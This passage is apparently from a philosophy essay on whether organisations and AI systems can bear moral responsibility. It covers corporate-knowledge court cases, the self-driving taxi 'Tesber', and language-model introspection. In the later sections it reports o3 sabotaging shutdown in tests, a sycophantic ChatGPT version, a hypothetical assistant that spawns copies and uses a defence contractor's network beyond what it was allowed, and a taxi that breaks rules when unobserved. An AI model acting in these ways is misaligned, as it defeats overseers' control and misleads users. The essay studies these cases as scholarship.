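The villagers might ask the company why it keeps closing their routes. A person asked this kind of question can at least try to look inward. In an organisation, somebody has to collect the evidence and take it to people who can speak for the organisation and change what it does. Minutes and other records serve as its memory, auditors compare its conduct with its policies, and investigators can ask why the two differ. Björnsson and Hess compare the flow of information to a company's board with the broadcasting of information in the global workspace theory of consciousness. By this analogy, a complaint that never leaves the depot is like the pothole that a driver steers round without noticing.

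Organisations have one advantage over individuals here, because the minutes of a meeting don't change the way memories do. But the secretary may have written them to make the decision look respectable, and the company's spokesman, like Hanson's press officer, may then sincerely repeat a false reason.

A criminal case from Boston shows how these checks can fail. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from the Bank of New England on 31 occasions. Each time, he handed one teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount, but the Bank of New England did not report his until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, Judge Bownes (1987) describes what information the bank already had. An internal memo in May 1983 had told branch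 managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. An auditor had discussed the rule with the head tellers at McDonough's branch. Employees had found his withdrawals odd and speculated that he was a bookmaker. A later internal investigation concluded that whoever managed the branch "would have to have known that something strange was going on".

The people at the bank who had the information did nothing with it. The bus company might fail earlier, by never sorting its complaints by where they came from. Even if it sorted them, the figures would show only that villagers wait longer. As with the manager's averages, this gap could come from disregard or from something more ordinary, such as a depot that is short of staff. If the directors saw the figures and left the bonus scheme as it was, that would be better evidence of disregard.

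Ignorance usually excuses an organisation less than it excuses a person. The manager who scores applications did not design her own mind, and she can't choose to see all her motives. A company, though, decides what to count, who sees the results and whether staff can report bad news safely. A company that can afford to measure its profits on every route can probably also afford to find out which passengers it is ignoring.

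### Can a court add up what employees know?

At the bank's trial, the jury had to decide whether the bank knew about the reporting requirement and wilfully failed to comply. The judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If three employees each knew a different part of the requirement, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that it could then be convicted merely for having poor internal communications. Bownes upheld the instruction, reasoning that corporations divide knowledge into compartments and should not be able to plead innocence because no one person had combined what the employees knew.

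The court did not apply this method to the bank's intent. The jury could find that the bank had acted wilfully only if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. There was evidence of both. One teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed no report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury nevertheless acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers on trial, and convicted only the bank, on 31 counts. The appeal court affirmed the conviction.

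Flagrant indifference comes close to what philosophers mean by poor quality of will. A bank that does little to inform and check its staff can show disregard without meaning any harm, like the driver who never thinks about cyclists. The case therefore allows courts to find a guilty attitude in an organisation, but not by adding together several innocent states of mind.

Another federal appeal court was more sceptical even about adding up employees' knowledge. Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any it had, but it was also working for companies involved in such recycling. A jury found that it had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment, and the total judgment against it came to about $6.5 million.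 The trial judge had told jurors to treat the employees' knowledge as a single pool.

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Judge Tatel (2010) held that the government could not prove a company's guilty knowledge by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who might never have been in contact. The court set aside the finding of false claims and ordered a new trial, although it thought a jury could have found from the evidence that the company acted knowingly. Tatel also cited the court's earlier decisions from 1996, when it said that several employees' negligent acts cannot be combined into a wrongful corporate intent, and from 2009, when it doubted whether a "collective intent" was legally sound.

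The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, because one concerns criminal law and the other civil law, but they still reflect a disagreement about what an organisation knows when its employees have not talked to each other. Suppose one engineer at the bus company knows that a certain brake part is weak, and a clerk in another town knows which buses contain it. Neither has told the other. The company may be negligent for keeping them apart, but it seems wrong to say that it knowingly sent out dangerous buses. The directors' case is different because when they voted on each premise, the company's own procedure combined their views and the company acted on the result, whereas nobody would have combined what the engineer and the clerk knew until a prosecutor did so.

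This supports the courts' reluctance to assemble an intent from fragments. But under a strict rule, a company could escape liability by keeping the people who know things away from the people who make its public statements. The law Tatel was applying partly deals with this by treating deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. He quotes a Senate report about "ostrich-like" conduct, in which senior officers insulate themselves from their subordinates' false claims. Officers who arrange not to know have a motive of their own, so a court doesn't have to combine several people's innocent states of mind to find a guilty one.

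### Agents that are not organisations

In *Socializing Responsibility* (2018), Levy suggests that several people could form a responsible agent without any board or charter. He would look for the response to reasons first and treat whatever produces it as the agent, whereas philosophers usually pick out an agent first and then ask whether it responds to reasons.

Levy adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, in which neuroscientists manipulate a man called Plum into murdering Ms White. In Levy's version, neither Plum nor any of the scientists understands what they are doing, because each handles only a small part of the information. Yet together they respond to reasons as a responsible person does, and would change course given a good enough reason. Levy thinks they may then together make up an agent. We might hold that agent to account by dissolving it, without punishing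 its members.

This differs from pooling the knowledge of the engineer and the clerk, because Levy's group has to respond as a whole to its information. Levy admits that few real groups may meet this requirement. A crowd or a profession can cause great harm without being able to consider an objection and change its mind.

Levy's more practical claim is that individuals depend on institutions for much of what they know and can do. "Moral Responsibility Ain't Just in the Head" (2015), by the philosopher Michelle Ciurria, likewise rejects the idea that responsibility depends only on what is inside a person, and Doris's social account of agency supports a similar view. Levy's practical claim is easier to accept, and it doesn't imply that people and their surroundings form a larger agent. If a nurse gives the wrong dose because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, the pharmacist's mistake may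 excuse her, but it doesn't make the two of them one agent who poisoned the patient.

Levy describes university admissions officers who apply criteria that seem to ignore race but favour applicants with the right cultural background over those with more ability. If the officers have no way of knowing this, he thinks they are not to blame for the overall pattern, even when there is no organised group to blame instead. He would rather reform the institutions than look for someone to blame.

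The rejected applicants may suspect that the system wants to keep them out. To support this, they would need evidence like that against the bus company, for example that when a university drops one unfair criterion, another with the same effect soon replaces it. Without such evidence, the pattern may have no motive behind it. The applicants could still show the figures to each university and ask it to change its criteria. A university that refused after seeing the figures would have to explain why.

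## Do these accounts apply to AI systems?

List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent don't mention a brain or feelings, so a machine might meet them, just as a company can. In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), List tentatively defended this comparison, arguing that companies and AI systems both pursue goals without being human, and that under certain conditions an AI system could also be morally responsible for what it does. But a company includes people who can hear a complaint and feel ashamed, while an AI system may not feel anything. This makes AI systems a hard case for theories that base responsibility on what an agent wants or cares about.

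### A human and a machine taxi driver

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, compare two taxi drivers. One, Travis, is a man who cares only about profit when he drives. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night he sees a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would waste time. It is dark and his passengers are deep in conversation, so he runs the man over.

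Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal on the road is to maximise profit. It has learned the same things about traffic rules, and it monitors its passengers as well as the road. It detects a man lying in the lane, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to achieve its goal, and does so.

Travis is ruthless because he is indifferent to the man's life. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber, the taxi, can be literally indifferent too. They use Arpaly and Schroeder's definition of moral indifference as a lack of intrinsic desire for what is right or good. They argue that Tesber can have intrinsic desires but has none to avoid killing people, and that this lack explains why it ran the man over. If so, the act manifests a lack of good will, and Tesber is blameworthy.

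They mean "blameworthy" only in the attributability sense. It would be fitting to judge Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it did, but it doesn't follow that anyone should punish it. They think this limited blame can still be useful because it lets people protest, show which norms they hold to, and start talking with one another about what happened, even if the taxi can't take part. On the same account, a care robot that acted on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering would show good will, and a combat drone that wanted only to kill people would show ill will.

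### Can a machine want anything?

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, so Altehenger and colleagues test Tesber against four theories.

| Theory | What it is to want profit | Does Tesber want profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | To tend to do whatever one represents as likely to bring profit | Yes |
| Teleofunctionalist | To have an inner state whose function is to cause such behaviour | Yes, if design or learning can give a state its function |
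| Reward | To have a learning system that treats profit as a reward | Yes, if it learns in this way |
| Phenomenological | To be disposed to feel pleasure when one comes to believe there is profit | Unknown, because researchers have not settled which physical systems have feelings |

A functionalist might object that Tesber's representations are not real beliefs because Tesber can't put them into words. Altehenger and colleagues answer that this standard would also deny desires to infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia. Their answer leaves the functionalist with little reason to exclude Tesber.

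The reward theory matters most here, because Arpaly and Schroeder hold it. A machine that learns by reinforcement tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised the score. Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber keeps learning this way on the road, but engineers often switch learning off before customers use a system. A taxi that had learned in a simulator and could no longer learn could run the man over in exactly the same way. The reward theory seems to imply that this taxi no longer wants profit, since profit no longer strengthens anything in it, while a functionalist would say that it wants profit as much as before. On the reward theory, whether the taxi is blameworthy would therefore depend on whether it can still learn, which seems to have little to do with how it treats pedestrians.

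### What must a missing desire explain?

A rock that falls on a walker also lacks any desire to avoid killing people, and nobody blames the rock. A lack of desire is grounds for blame only if it explains what happened, and not every absence does. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that crops can fail because the rains did not arrive, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though such aliens would have saved the crops. The missing rain explains the failure because rain, unlike the aliens, could easily have come.

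Altehenger and colleagues therefore require that the missing desire be present and make a difference in some nearby possible world, meaning a way things could easily have gone. This rules out rocks, which could not easily have had desires. Tesber meets the requirement because its programmers could have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have learned one, and it would then have stopped.

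This test excludes the rock but not every innocent object. Suppose a factory makes an ordinary car and very nearly fits it with a computer that wants to avoid killing people. The handbrake fails, and the car rolls into someone. With the computer, the car would have stopped itself. The missing desire therefore makes a difference in a nearby world, yet the car is no more indifferent than the rock.

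Another part of Arpaly and Schroeder's definition excludes the car. The lack of good will must explain the act by rationalising it, which means making sense of it in light of what the agent wants. Rolling downhill serves nothing the car wants, whereas running the man over serves Tesber's desire for profit, and nothing else Tesber wants counts against it. Altehenger and colleagues say in a note that they see no obstacle to Tesber's meeting this requirement. They may be right, but the requirement matters more to the argument than a note suggests. A lack of good will is a fault only in something that already acts for ends of its own, so the argument depends on Tesber really wanting profit.

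The test of nearby worlds has other problems. Altehenger and colleagues use it to explain why their view doesn't make toddlers and dogs blameworthy. A toddler could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so its absence doesn't explain what the toddler does. But the same may be true of a man whose brain has never allowed him to care about anyone, and they cite philosophers who think that psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. The test also makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend oddly on its makers. If they were too callous ever to have considered giving a taxi any concern for pedestrians, the world in which Tesber has that concern is more remote, so the test makes Tesber less blameworthy.

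Altehenger and colleagues add that it would not be so bad if toddlers and dogs turned out to be blameworthy, since this kind of blame does not justify punishment. That makes their conclusion about Tesber easier to accept, but also less important.

### A character that someone else designed

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that no robot can be responsible, because other people design and program its goals. They think a robot is like a person whose values someone else has secretly manipulated. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if neuroscientists had made him so. Travis's history, like JoJo's, might make it unfair to punish him, but it would not make him any kinder.

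The reply works for attributability, but it gives no reason to resent Tesber. The case for blaming the taxi's makers is also much simpler because it doesn't require a theory of machine desire. Anyone who builds a taxi that wants nothing but profit has shown little concern for pedestrians. Altehenger and colleagues accept that designers and users may be blameworthy too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an even simpler machine, one that learns to play the video game Space Invaders. It adjusts its moves flexibly and has information about which ones are likely to work, so it might seem to meet both the control condition and the epistemic condition. Yet nobody would praise it for saving the Earth's cities from the aliens. The entry suggests several things that may be missing:

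- It has one short-term goal, where a person has many connected concerns and plans that last for years.
- It has no sense of right and wrong.
- It may lack consciousness, which Levy's theory requires.
- It can't criticise or change the aim that its makers gave it.

Tesber probably lacks most of these too. How much this matters depends on the theory. Wolf would say that Tesber isn't sane, in her sense, without any grasp of right and wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder, however, require only that its acts manifest what it wants or fails to want. Control over one's aims can't mean having created them all, since that would excuse everyone, not only JoJo.

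According to the entry, some of these gaps will probably shrink, and machines may surpass people in other ways. Human working memory holds only about seven items, while an artificial system might reason with thousands. Such a machine could compare an act with far more of its aims than a person can, but it would still need some aim that counted against the act.

### Does a language model choose what it writes?

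Most AI systems that people now talk to are built on language models. Developers train these on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a program picks one, and the process repeats. If the program picks partly at random, the same question can produce different answers.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the variation sampling produces in a model's output is not choice. A person is the author of an act when she acts for reasons and regards the act as her own, and randomness provides neither. This is correct, but it shows only that sampling doesn't make a model an agent. We would still have to decide whether the model acts for reasons if the program always picked the most probable token and nothing were random.

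Keshet's main argument is that responsibility requires an agent who can commit herself to an action and whose commitments mean something to her. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality and argues that a thermometer lacks it. Its reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way. A wrong reading is a malfunction, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer, because they learn statistical relations between tokens without grasping what the tokens mean. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

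If this is right, it also counts against Tesber, since a desire for profit has to be about profit. But functionalists believe that a state is a desire if it does the job of a desire, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. That may be so, but functionalists don't think matching a person's outward behaviour is enough, because they also care about how the states inside a system interact.

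Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. Keshet describes models that only learn to continue human text, and says that sampling plays no part in training. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a later stage in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The model learns to give up on dead ends and try other approaches. Its behaviour then depends on what has succeeded as well as on human text, which brings the model closer to Tesber, though this doesn't prove that it has reasons of its own.

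People also contradict themselves about promises, so that example is less decisive than it looks. How people respond when someone points out the contradiction matters more.

### Can a machine be committed to a norm?

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, makes an agent's response to falling short of a norm central to accountability. An accountable agent must be able to adhere to norms, which takes more than behaving as they require. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein says that someone committed to a norm is prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better. A woman can be committed to helping people in need while admitting that she does too little.

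On this view, a system that isn't committed to a norm deserves no praise for obeying it, and if it breaks the norm, it is incompetent but not accountable. Tesber has no commitment to sparing pedestrians, so the killing shows only that it is unfit to drive. Altehenger and colleagues consider Tesber blameworthy because it lacks this commitment, but here the same lack exempts it from accountability. The two views are compatible, because one concerns attributability and the other accountability, but together they suggest that Tesber's case supports disapproval at most.

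Travis isn't committed to sparing pedestrians either, and we would surely hold him accountable. Fleig-Goldstein could answer that Travis has the capacity for such a commitment, as most adults do. The two drivers would then differ in what they are capable of, since their motives that night are the same.

Engineers would need some way to tell whether a machine has the capacity. Fleig-Goldstein proposes looking for meta-reflection, the ability to keep performing as well as one's limits allow by changing one's method when those limits change. For example, a driver who is committed to safety will slow down when she notices that she is tired. He argues that this ability is necessary and sufficient for having a commitment.

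Following a rule skilfully in different conditions is good evidence that an agent is pursuing an aim and not just repeating a habit. But a smuggler may keep to the speed limit just as skilfully, whether tired or alert, only because he doesn't want the police to search his van, and not because he thinks he ought to obey it. To learn whether he is committed to the rule, we would have to see how he drives where there are no police and how he reacts to criticism. Tesber would fail that test, since it has learned to break the rules when nobody is watching.

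### What would the motive belong to?

Tesber is a single car with one main goal, but language models are harder to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out some small, cheap models to test the network. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and the remaining AI systems insist that they did what he allowed.

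If some motive lay behind this, it might belong to a single running instance, to the model, to a character the model adopts, or to the whole group. *The Pando Problem*, a 2025 essay on AI individuality, illustrates the difficulty with Pando, an aspen grove in Utah whose roughly 47,000 trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system. Someone cutting wood can treat each trunk as a separate tree, because felling one leaves the others standing, but a biologist may count the grove as a single organism.

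An instance is one run of a model, such as the run that handles a particular conversation. It has its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far, so a motive that comes from these, such as finishing one user's spreadsheet, seems to belong to the instance. But an instance may last only a few minutes so, like the agents in Sebo's thought experiment, it will often be gone before anyone can complain to it.

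Other dispositions appear in thousands of conversations at once. In 2025 OpenAI found that a version of ChatGPT had become so eager to please that it encouraged users' doubts and negative emotions. This tendency came from training rather than from any single conversation. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that all its instances share. If this tendency was a motive, it therefore belongs more plausibly to the model than to any one conversation. But the weights do nothing until someone runs them, and the same weights can support very different behaviour.

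That is why *The Pando Problem* also considers characters. Given different instructions or further training, one model can write as a polite assistant or as a sneaky one. With enough examples, developers could probably also train a different model to play much the same character. If a model deceives people only when it is playing the sneaky assistant, the character looks something like an alter. The comparison is limited because two alters share a childhood, while two characters may share only what the model learned in training. As with alters, it would still help to find out what information the character could use and whether any of it counted against the deception.

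Groups of instances fit List's comparison with companies most closely. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed a motive to a large set of cooperating agents. This could mean that the group had a motive of its own, or only that most of its members had the same one. Like the bus company, a group of instances could combine its members' judgements into a decision that most of them would reject. The group would have a motive of its own if a priority kept guiding it after instances that didn't share that priority replaced its members.

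Acting alike is weaker evidence of group agency. *The Pando Problem* suggests that models with similar training might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the others will do. But a thousand instances that respond the same way to the same prompt are not a group agent, any more than drivers who all brake at the same sharp bend are.

### Counting agents by their goals

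Arbel and colleagues propose drawing the boundaries of an agent around shared goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for her sister, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty keeps doing wrong, and the law can deter them only by treating them as one agent.

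Experiments might show which kind of twin an AI system resembles. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether OpenAI's model o3 would let researchers shut it down. It sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told in an added sentence that this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. However, the added sentence also makes the situation more like a story about a threatened machine, and a model trained on such stories might resist because the machines in them usually do.

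Counting by goals suits Arbel and colleagues' purpose, which is to make the law deter harm, but it is less suitable for deciding who deserves blame. If Betty robs a bank and Anna only hopes that she succeeds, punishing both might prevent the next robbery, but Anna hasn't robbed anyone. The method also requires us to identify the goals before we can say whose they are. Arbel and colleagues admit that this is difficult, because two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

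Their solution is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, owned by people and run by AI systems. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and a digital certificate would connect each of its acts to its owners. The AI systems would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the money they needed. Corporations that shared control with the wrong systems would eventually go bankrupt. If this worked, a court would know who should pay without counting the agents inside the corporation. A victim could then receive compensation, but she would not learn which system, if any, had been indifferent to her.

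### Can a model report its own motives?

Unlike Tesber, a language model can answer when someone asks why it did something. But it has learned from human explanations, so it could produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected what it did. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's explanations of their own behavior have the same problem.

Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 research by Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and others as evidence that models can discover their own goals by introspection. The method is similar to that of the study of people choosing homes, which Morris also led. The researchers trained models to choose between options such as flats, using randomly set weights for each attribute, and then asked the models how much each attribute mattered. The models' answers matched their trained weights considerably better than chance. The researchers knew the right answers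 because they had set the weights, whereas with people they have to infer them from behaviour. But a model that can report how much it values a balcony might still be unable to report a motive that its training taught it to conceal.

The same year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published Jack Lindsey's study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey identified the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added that pattern to the model's activity, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time.

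Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said it was an accident. But when he had also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for writing it. The model's denial therefore depended partly on its own earlier states, not only on how odd the word looked. These results, from 2025 models, suggest that a model's report of its motives, like a person's, is evidence of those motives but doesn't prove them.

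Researchers could try to bypass the reports and look for motives inside the model. Fleig-Goldstein doubts that this will work in the foreseeable future. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2024 that existing methods for detecting what a model believes could fail after a change as simple as adding "not" to a sentence. Another method treats the probability that a model will agree with a statement as the model's degree of belief in that statement. This works only if the model aims solely to report the truth, so it can't identify a lie. Motives may be even harder to detect than beliefs. Even if a scan of someone's brain revealed a representation of a dog on a mat, we might not be able to tell whether she believed the dog was there, wanted it there or dreaded it. These are serious problems with current methods, but they don't show that better ones are impossible.

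In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published research on workspace-like representations in language models that may bear on Levy's condition that an agent be conscious of what makes an act wrong. That condition concerns access to information, so a model might meet it if the relevant facts were available to the processes it uses to plan, answer questions and compare its aims. This is an inference from Levy's theory, not an experimental finding about responsibility.

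Tesber shows why meeting the condition would not be enough for responsibility. It has detected a man and inferred that it will run him over. If this information is available throughout the system, Tesber has better access to what it is doing than the manager has to her discrimination. But when the manager learns that she discriminates, she can compare this with her belief in fairness, whereas Tesber could check the killing against all its goals and find no conflict.

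### Intent as a legal function

A court can decide who must pay for an accident involving a machine without settling what the machine wants. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that legal intent has always been more than a description of someone's inner state, because the law uses it to decide which agreements bind people, who deserves punishment and who should bear a risk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed a contract to sell his farm claimed that he was joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to take him seriously.

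American statutes already recognise contracts that electronic systems make without a person reviewing them. The necessary intent comes from someone's decision to use the system for that purpose. Gervais and Nay would extend this approach by specifying when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The court would then attribute the conduct to identifiable people or companies, much as it holds employers liable for what their employees do at work. They argue that a machine without a mind can sometimes count as acting intentionally in law, but they oppose making AI systems legal persons.

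Under this approach, the dead man's family could sue the taxi company. A court could treat the collision as deliberate when calculating damages, without deciding whether Tesber really wanted profit. Blaming or imprisoning the company's managers would require evidence that they were at fault themselves. If they kept Tesber on the road knowing that it broke rules when nobody was watching, they were at least reckless. If they had tested it carefully and it had behaved well in every test, they might owe the family compensation without deserving much blame.

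Arbel and colleagues think that making people liable will not be enough, because owners can't review every decision an AI system makes. They compare this approach to a legal system in which only Wal-Mart, and never the employee, could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage. The comparison supports finding some way to deter AI systems directly, but an employee, unlike Tesber, can understand why people condemn him. A fine might teach Tesber that killing pedestrians is expensive, but it would then stop for the man in the lane only to serve the same goal it had served by running him over. The people who gave it no other goal can understand why that was wrong, and they could have tested how it drove in the dark before letting it carry passengers.
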